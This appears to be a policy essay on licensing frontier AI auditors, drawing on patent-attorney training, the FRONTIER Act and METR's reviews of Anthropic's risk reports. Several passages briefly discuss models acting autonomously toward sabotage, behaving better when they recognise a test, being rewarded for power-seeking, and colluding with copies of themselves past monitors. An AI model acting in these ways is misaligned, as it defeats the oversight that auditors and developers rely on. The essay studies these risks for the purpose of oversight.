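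The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the nonprofit was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision. Officials would therefore consider the qualifications of individual staff only as part of the organisation's application. The licensing provisions don't require anyone to hold a degree, train under supervision or pass an examination. The Under Secretary could probably add such conditions by regulation, as California's agency could for its own IVOs.

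The licensed IVO would have a harder task than an Illinois auditor because it would have to judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough. The test in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains. A biologist might be able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but her training would not prepare her to weigh that against faster drug research. It is hard to think of a degree that would.

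This task may not have been new in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the June draft's defined terms, but Cybersecurity Dive described the IVOs' job under that draft as checking compliance with transparency rules.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the nonprofit's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The nonprofit would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

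Under that last rule, an IVO can be punished for bad results as well as bad conduct. A patent attorney, by contrast, does not lose her licence because a court later invalidates a patent she obtained. The rule gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, but the IVO might also list every conceivable weakness in its reports so that it can later show it had flagged whichever one mattered.

The main risk to an IVO would also be losing its licence. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, unless someone proves that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues also favour some protection, because auditors could otherwise face claims far larger than their fees and refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They would protect only auditors who follow best practice, and they warn against leaving neither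 the auditor nor the developer liable.

The very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so if no suitable organisation applied, they would not need one at all. Like the second exception in the EU's code of practice, this keeps a shortage of evaluators from holding up new models, but the licensing standard could then delay the assessments it is supposed to improve.

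Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act may have been among them, since one measure in the report would require outside audits of advanced AI developers. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

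### What practitioners said about certificates

Few of the people who would need these licences have had a public say in their design. The best evidence of what practitioners want is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It draws on interviews with 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. It covers AI assurance in general, including checks of hiring software for bias, so only part of it concerns frontier models.

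The interviewees said the work requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. One said, "We definitely need people that can turn legal requirements into technical specifications." Patent attorneys do something close to the reverse when they turn a technical drawing into legal claims. But the interviewees doubted that one person would have deep expertise in all three areas, and they preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each.

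Groves and colleagues add that such a team works only if its members can explain their findings to one another. For example, a lawyer must explain a legal doctrine clearly enough for an engineer to design a test around it. An audit team might therefore do better with one or two members who combine legal and technical skills, as patent attorneys do, than with a whole team of them, though Groves and colleagues do not compare the two.

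Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they agreed much less about who should provide it. Many suggested their own organisation. One proposed that Britain's national accreditation service approve the providers. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional rules.

Some also doubted that the best auditors would apply, since experienced auditors already have a reputation and gain little from another certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that if only beginners applied, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. A compulsory licence would solve this by making everyone apply, and grandfathering would exempt experienced auditors from the examination. But the regulator would then have to decide whose experience was sufficient, which is difficult in a field where practitioners disagree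 about what an audit is.

The study makes seven recommendations. The most relevant is to certify people in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation, so they can add specialties later. Governments could run the certification themselves or accredit the bodies that do. The study cites toxicologists, who must renew their certification every five years, as a precedent for regular renewal.

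Groves and colleagues also want practitioners to settle which skills every auditor needs and which only specialists need. They ask governments to support training, and they ask standards bodies to write both general and specialised standards. Their other three recommendations are to encourage companies that buy AI to ask for assurance, to show clients how assurance serves their business, and to build a strong ethical culture among auditors.

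None of the seven proposals calls for a compulsory degree or a fixed period of supervised practice. An examination would fit, since the study describes certification as usually involving training and examinations.

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their fifteen interviews cannot represent the whole field, and that several interviewees worked for organisations that might sell the training or set the standards. Their study is useful for showing where practitioners disagree, but it doesn't test whether certified people do better audits.

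### The certificates that already exist

BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, each under its own programme, according to Groves and colleagues. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, which also certifies people in data protection, offers a course and certificate in AI governance.

The governance certificate is for people who manage AI risks inside a company. Such training covers a broad range of subjects, including policy and regulation, whereas an auditor concentrates on measuring a system and checking claims about it. Someone with the certificate might be well prepared to write a company's procedure for approving new models, but the certificate would be weak evidence that she could judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good.

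Auditor certificates are closer to the work of auditing frontier AI, but most experience in AI auditing comes from older systems. Methods for finding bias in software that ranks job applicants are fairly well established, while methods for frontier models are still changing. One interviewee estimated that the practices for evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, an auditor certified on chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

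Groves and colleagues worry that people with a general certificate may think it qualifies them for specialised work and wrongly declare a system safe. Under the July bill, an IVO could list such certificates among its staff's qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to decide how much weight to give them.

| | Accreditation programme | Licensed IVO in the July bill | Modular certificate |
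|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets approval** | Individual auditors and firms | Organisations | Individual auditors |
| **On what proof** | Basic competence, with optional specialties; firms also need quality procedures | Independence, methods and staff qualifications | Competence in one or more tracks |
| **Who approves** | A programme run by the evaluation field, later a PCAOB-style overseer | Under Secretary of Commerce | A government or an accredited certifying body |
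| **Who can withdraw approval** | The overseer | Under Secretary | Not settled; two interviewees suggested a role for regulators |
| **Degree** | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Supervised practice** | Possible through limited roles, but not compulsory | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Examination** | Not specified | Not specified | Likely, but without a syllabus |

### Fixing the methods too early

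A licence can preserve bad methods if regulators write them into its conditions. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed would accept an imperfect standard as a start, while others feared it would turn audits into a formality. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount. New York City's law on hiring software requires auditors to measure bias with a particular ratio but doesn't require them to check whether the software is accurate.

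Brundage and colleagues share the concern, since official standards can take years to update while AI changes within months. They propose keeping the aims of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. For example, an overseer might require auditors to find out what a model can do when a skilled person tries to misuse it, without specifying which test to use.

Under the July bill, an applicant's plan has to include an explanation of how its methods will stay up to date, and the IVO can lose its licence if they do not. This seems better suited to frontier AI than an examination with a fixed syllabus, but it relies on officials noticing when a method is out of date. An IVO could also lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a way that materially impaired its work. Switching to a better test should not count as an impairment, but a cautious IVO might keep using the old one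 until the Under Secretary approved the change.

### Who might gain control of the licence

Developers could weaken a licensing system by influencing either the auditors or the body that approves them. Some proposals come from developers themselves. Anthropic suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators in its June 2026 policy framework, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers know the technology well, but a body that depended on their money might hesitate to approve the toughest auditors.

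Brundage and colleagues propose funding their overseer from several sources and reserving a significant share of its board seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the overseer.

Keeping auditors independent may be hard because many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

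They also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence at risk if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many. The firm could also work for clients outside frontier AI, or the limit could be set higher.

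The July bill would require IVOs to prove that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. They would also have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to suppress bad findings. But the developer would still choose its IVO, so the IVO would have a reason to be lenient in order to keep the contract. The opinion article *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill "a meaningful step forward" but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

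Large accounting firms could also end up with most of the work. One of the auditors in *Going pro?* said this had largely happened under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose audits were so demanding to organise that small firms struggled to compete. An IVO licence or California's register could favour large firms in the same way.

Subcontracting would help a small lab that had excellent biologists but no compliance department. Brundage and colleagues want large firms to work with specialists, and the July bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment as long as it stays responsible for the whole. For its part of the work, the lab would still have to meet the same rules on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on barriers to entering the market. Its reports might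 reveal that a few firms had taken over the market, but Congress would have to act on them.

### Researchers without a licence

A licensing system might also exclude independent researchers, who find many problems without being hired to look for them. A developer could refuse to share information with a graduate student because she isn't a licensed auditor. It could also suspend her account for trying to make its model misbehave, even if she intended to report any fault she found.

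Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people work on audits and would protect good-faith researchers who disclose their findings responsibly from lawsuits and account suspensions. Developers could promise this protection without waiting for a law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

The licence in the July bill covers only the work of an IVO, so the student could still test a public model and publish her results. But she would have no right to the developer's internal records, which a licensed IVO could demand. If those records contained the best evidence, as they did in METR's autumn assessment, she could question the IVO's conclusion but would struggle to check it.

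## Applying the patent-attorney model to AI auditors without settled law

Germany requires patent attorneys to have a degree, complete supervised practice and pass an examination. None of the proposals for approving AI auditors combines all three. A regulator that required all three would first have to decide whether a degree such as computer science qualified.

### Which degrees would count

Any list of qualifying degrees would include computer science, because auditors run models, read logs and check code. It would need biology and chemistry for audits of weapons risks, and a route to certification for security testers, whom Britain certifies without requiring a degree. Even this list would exclude people with skills that outside reviewers have needed.

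Much of METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report concerned the staff survey. METR criticized the coarse answer options and the opening, which told employees that the survey would help rule a higher risk level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought all of this could have led employees to understate what the model could do. Psychology and statistics graduates learn to look for such flaws, but they might fail a degree rule like Germany's, which doesn't count even mathematics in itself as a technical subject.

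Other parts of an audit need little computer science. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three layers: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and the company's governance, including who can stop a release. An experienced accountant could probably do the governance audits, which, according to the paper, can use established methods with few specialised technical tools.

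A list of degrees broad enough to cover all this work would exclude few graduates, so a listed degree would be weak evidence that an auditor understood AI models. A narrow list would exclude useful people from a field that has too few. A separate list for each specialty would make more sense, but the regulator would have to keep revising the lists, and the USPTO's experience suggests that the regulator would add AI degrees late.

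A regulator of AI auditors could also test technical skill directly, as CREST does, instead of relying on a degree. The best remaining argument for a degree is that it might show someone can learn to handle future models, whereas a practical test shows whether they can handle current ones. If so, the EPO's rule, which accepts equivalent knowledge, would suit AI auditing better than Germany's.

### Who would train the first auditors

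Trainee patent attorneys in Germany learn from attorneys who were themselves trained by attorneys. The first trainee AI auditors would have supervisors who had never held the licence, but the EPO's first examiners had not passed its examination either. Finding somewhere for the trainees to practise would be harder, because AI developers hold the best evidence.

Something like a training placement has existed since October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

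A trainee on such a team would see how a developer really makes decisions, but she would also depend on the developer for her training. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic can send METR's staff away. Gyges also objects to METR receiving free credits for running models and to friendships between its staff and developers' employees. METR has disclosed "strong social ties" of this kind.

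Gyges, a hostile critic, calls the banking comparison a malicious lie, but METR's own account supports a milder version of the complaint. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced this arrangement and some later decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but a trainee on that project would have learned which arguments to avoid as well as how to assess a risk.

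Patent trainees also spend most of their time with people who represent companies, but they are training to represent companies themselves. They see the other side during their eight months at the patent office and the court. For AI auditors, the regulator could instead require most of the training to be with an independent evaluator or a public body, with short placements at two or more developers. A public body could pay the trainees. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors, and a regulator could apply the same rule to trainees after a placement.

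Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Government funding for evaluators could also pay for trainees.

Secrecy would limit what trainee auditors could learn from one another. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only researchers working directly on an unreleased model receive the most sensitive information, and they discuss it under codenames. German patent trainees from different firms can discuss real cases in their study groups because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, but the most instructive AI audits might never be published in full.

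### Thirty-four months of changing rules

If our computer scientist had begun a German-style course in January 2024, she would have finished in November 2026. These are some of the rules that changed while she trained.

| Date | Month of training | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 5 | Google DeepMind publishes its first safety framework |
| August 2024 | 8 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
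| October 2024 | 10 | Anthropic rewrites its framework |
| January 2025 | 13 | The US government revokes a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their most powerful models |
| February 2025 | 14 | Google DeepMind revises its framework |
| April 2025 | 16 | OpenAI rewrites its framework |
| July 2025 | 19 | The EU's code of practice appears |
| September 2025 | 21 | California adopts its transparency law; Google DeepMind revises its framework again |
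| December 2025 | 24 | New York adopts its transparency law |
| February 2026 | 26 | Anthropic rewrites its framework again |
| July 2026 | 31 | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| August 2026 | 32 | The European Commission gains the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models |
| September 2026 | 33 | California passes its two laws on AI auditors |

The German law course lasts about two years, so she would have completed hers in the month New York acted. She would have studied an executive order that no longer applied and missed the first American law to require an audit. Her technical knowledge would also have become dated. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about nine releases during her training.

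The European Patent Convention dates from 1973. Its member states have revised it as a whole only once, in a 2000 revision that took effect in December 2007. A narrower amendment in 1991 concerned how long patents last. A patent trainee who started in January 2024 therefore finished under the same treaty they started with.

This comparison makes patent law look a little more stable than it is, because the EPO's detailed rules and case law change much more often than the treaty. Those changes mostly add to a structure that a trainee already knows, though. She may have to learn a new deadline for replying to an examiner, but the question of whether an invention is new stays the same.

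### What examiners could not mark

NetChoice's complaint that AI auditing lacked recognised standards covers at least three gaps. They need different remedies, and only one of them involves legislation.

Unsettled statutes are the easiest problem to deal with. Examiners could test the law as it stood on a cut-off date, as the EPO does, and give certificates an expiry date, as CREST does. The American laws are starting to resemble one another. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that Illinois largely modelled its Act on those of California and New York, apart from the audit requirement. An examination could test what the laws have in common, such as the duty to publish a framework, and leave out details that might soon change.

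A more serious gap is that there is no agreed measure of adequate safety. Suppose an examiner gave candidates the evidence behind Anthropic's August report and asked whether AI was speeding up the company's research by more or less than a factor of two. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, and METR offered two explanations for the difference. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

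A candidate could defend either answer. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Even an exact figure would not show how much acceleration is safe. Legislators could set a limit, but examiners would then test whether candidates knew that limit, and it might be wrong. Closing this gap requires better science and a public decision about how much risk to accept.

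The remaining gap is that the company under audit writes many of the criteria, whereas a patent applicant cannot choose the test for whether her invention is new. Anthropic's February case depended on whether a model could *fully* automate research, but by August the company was reporting whether AI had doubled the pace. The newer question may be better, given METR's objection to the older one. But a developer can make such a change without asking a legislature, and it could also change a question for the worse.

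A law could fix this by setting minimum content for frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants. In the meantime, examiners could write a framework for an invented developer and test whether candidates can tell which promises are clear enough to audit. The EPO does something similar when it gives chemists an exam question about an unfamiliar kind of concrete. Examiners should not make candidates memorise each company's thresholds.

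### A trial syllabus

An auditor needs many skills that do not depend on settled standards, and this is the best reply to the objection that such standards are missing. She has to notice when a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, keep secrets, and disclose anything that might bias her. Regulators could test for these skills now.

Gomez and colleagues give some support for this. They expect findings about a model to go out of date quickly, because people keep discovering new ways to misuse it. Findings about access controls should last longer, and findings about governance longest. It seems reasonable to infer that auditors' knowledge goes out of date in the same order. A regulator could therefore examine auditors on governance and evidence once, and require a separate certificate in model testing that expired after perhaps a year.

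METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would provide realistic exam questions. The series began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) may be the most useful for examiners. In it, METR considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The syllabus below adapts tasks from several reviews, though METR did not write them for that purpose.

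| Unit | Task for the candidate | What examiners could mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | Compare a summary of a 16-person survey with the individual answers, one of which is missing | Whether she finds the miscount |
| Survey design | Rewrite a leading question and its answer options | Whether she removes the bias and lets people report a very low probability |
| Severity | Grade objections as minor, significant or critical, depending on how they affect the conclusion | Her reasons, within a range of acceptable grades |
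| New information | Revise a finding as the developer supplies more facts | Whether her confidence moves in the right direction |
| Redactions | Judge hidden passages by their scope, the reason given, the balance of interests and their importance to the conclusion | Whether she applies all four tests |
| Model testing | Explain what good behaviour proves if the model may have recognised the test | Whether she sees the weakness and can suggest a better test |
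| Confidentiality and independence | Decide who may see each document, and disclose editing rights, free credits and personal ties | Whether she leaks or omits anything important |

The unit on new information could follow a real exchange. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used to train Opus 4.6 to see whether they rewarded the model for seeking power. METR first considered the description of this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more results and an account of a human review. METR became less certain when it learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but regained much of its confidence on learning that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in those tasks.

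Examiners could reveal these facts one at a time. Two good auditors might disagree about how much the failed scans matter, but neither should become more confident on hearing about them. This lets examiners mark an answer without first agreeing on how safe the model is.

Another question could test technical and legal knowledge together. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, while the public version gave it as below two. A candidate would have to judge whether the public sentence was misleading under a law like Illinois's, and then improve it. She should notice that 1.97 is less than two and that Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but also see why METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

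The model testing unit would need the most frequent changes. In March, METR doubted some of Anthropic's evidence because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave better than usual. Candidates would also need to understand the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, because a tester who examined only the model would miss the software's effect on performance. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that better software of this kind could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports.

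A syllabus based on these reviews would be clearly biased, because nearly all of them are by one nonprofit, METR, and concern one developer, Anthropic. METR has also summarised a review of OpenAI's methods for its gpt-oss models. Candidates might just learn to write like METR. In its reviews of March, May and November 2026, METR criticised some of Anthropic's evidence or thresholds but agreed that the risk was low or very low, and neither spring review used the "critical" grade. Examiners would therefore have to invent a case in which the developer's main conclusion was wrong, so that candidates could not always safely agree with it.

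Nobody has shown that people who score well on such tasks do better audits. A regulator could at least ask experienced evaluators, financial auditors and recent graduates to take a trial exam paper before it counted toward certification. If the evaluators did no better than the graduates, the regulator should rewrite the paper. Even a good paper of this kind would not test whether candidates can judge adequacy.

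### Training 36 auditors by October 2029

Suppose 40 people are already good enough to train others, and each starts training one person in December 2026. For scale, Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees, and believes only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. If training takes 34 months and trainees pass at Germany's 2025 rate of 89%, about 36 new auditors will qualify in October 2029 (40 × 0.89 = 35.6).

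The Illinois audits will have begun 21 months earlier, and California's register will have been open for nine months. Neither state requires a licence like this, so audits could still go ahead. But if Illinois reserved its audits for people who had completed the full training, nobody could lawfully sign one in 2028. Grandfathering the 40 supervisors would solve this.

| Date | Licensed auditors without grandfathering | Licensed auditors if the first 40 are admitted |
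|---|---|---|
| January 2028, Illinois audits begin | 0 | 40 |
| January 2029, California's register opens | 0 | 40 |
| October 2029, first trainees qualify | 36 | 76 |
| August 2032, second group qualifies | 104 | 144 |

The last row assumes that the first 36 immediately start training others alongside the original 40, and that about 68 of their 76 trainees pass. In the column without grandfathering, the 40 keep teaching but never receive a licence.

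These figures are optimistic. No such course or examination exists, so training cannot begin this month. Some trainees would drop out or take jobs at developers. Germany's pass rate also reflects careful selection and an established course. If candidates did only as well as those who sat the EPO's paper D in 2026, about 23 would pass.

Taking two trainees each would double the first group to about 71, but it would still not be ready until October 2029. Shortening the training to a year would make the first group ready in December 2027, a month before the Illinois audits begin. So a regulator that wanted trained auditors by 2028 would have to shorten the 34-month training.

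Whether 40 auditors would be enough depends on how much they examined. METR's autumn assessment took about 27.5 weeks of one person's work to address one question. A yearly audit covering ten questions of that size would need about six people, each working 46 weeks, so the six companies that signed the White House pledge would together need about 36 auditors. If each of the 40 spent a quarter of their time supervising a trainee, they could do only the work of 30, although the trainees would make up some of the difference.

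Grandfathering also requires a rule about how much experience is enough. The EPO's requirement of five years of regular practice would exclude almost everyone, since the list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023, less than five years before the Illinois audits start. Germany's ten-year requirement would probably exclude everyone. A three-year requirement, which Germany accepted in 1949, would admit people who had started by January 2025.

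A short period of practice proves little about quality, so the regulator might do better to read each applicant's past audits. It could do this more easily for METR's staff, who have published reviews, than for people whose work has stayed confidential. In October 2029, more than half of all licensed auditors would never have taken the examination, and they would have trained and probably examined everyone who had. If the regulator chose the first 40 badly, their habits could spread through the profession. It could limit the damage by giving them temporary licences and requiring them to pass the examination within, say, five years.

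### Loyalty to the public and errors that stay hidden

The attorney who drafted the shaft seal claims works for the pump manufacturer, and several people outside the company have reasons to look for her mistakes. A patent examiner may object, a competitor may oppose the patent, and a court may declare it invalid.

An AI auditor's mistakes can stay hidden because the public she is supposed to serve usually cannot see the evidence, and the developer has little reason to complain about an overly favorable report. Even an honest developer may overlook a problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. An auditor who had approved the classifier during that time would have learned of her error only because Anthropic found and disclosed the gap.

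Years without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish good auditors from bad ones. Suppose an auditor puts the yearly risk at 1% when it is really 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power), compared with 90% if she were right. Both of METR's spring reviews gave weight to Opus 4.6's record in public use. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it comes after release, when a warning is less useful.

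Some audit work gives faster feedback. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could confirm directly. A licensing body could also create a mock developer, hide problems in its records and see which auditors found them. This test would measure only the kinds of mistakes the body had thought of, but the public would still learn more from it than from a clean audit report.

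The difference in loyalty affects what a licence should demand. A good patent attorney follows her client's instructions and presents its case as well as she honestly can, but an auditor who did that would be failing at her job. Patent attorneys also have duties to the legal system, but their training mostly prepares them to argue for one side.

Refusing fees does not solve this. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it still needs companies to give it access. Their control over what it publishes has varied. METR disclosed that Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could redact their own confidential information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. A licence could set the same terms for every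 audit, so that evaluators would not have to negotiate them with the companies they examine.

Someone other than the developer's managers could also choose the auditor. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk report but has not done so. If it did, the review would resemble a financial audit, in which shareholders normally appoint the auditor. But the trust is part of Anthropic's structure, so an auditor appointed by a government would be more independent.

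### One licence for a team and its AI tools

The patent attorney could draft the claims for the shaft seal herself and take responsibility for every word. Few people could do that for a whole AI audit. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An auditor who signed a report combining their work would have to rely on colleagues for conclusions she could not check.

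Licensing the lead auditor personally would still give a regulator someone to hold responsible. The lead could make sure that the team had examined every important risk and that its findings did not contradict one another. But if a biologist on the team had chosen a poor test, punishing the lead might not be fair or useful. This licence would work better alongside separate approval for specialists and for the firm, much as Britain's CHECK scheme approves both testers and their employers.

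Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and to use AI summaries of material too sensitive to share directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free credits from Anthropic in the autumn assessment, mostly for data analysis. If auditors use a developer's own models to analyse evidence about that developer, a fault in the models could affect both the evidence and the analysis. Auditors could reduce this risk by repeating important steps with another company's model and checking a sample by hand.

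The same problem can arise inside a developer. METR noted that Anthropic relied largely on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade some tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. An auditor has to know when a model's grades are good enough and when a person should read the transcripts.

Examiners could test candidates by giving them an AI-written analysis with several planted errors, including a plausible conclusion that the data do not support. The test would have right answers, and it would suit auditors, who may spend more time checking analysis than producing it. An exam that banned AI, as a traditional one might, would test candidates on a way of working that is disappearing.

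Automation also changes how long an audit lasts. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, and software to monitor the parts that change fastest. That software might miss a dangerous change while the auditor who signed the original report is not watching, so a licensing body would need authority over the firm that built and ran the monitoring as well as over the auditor.
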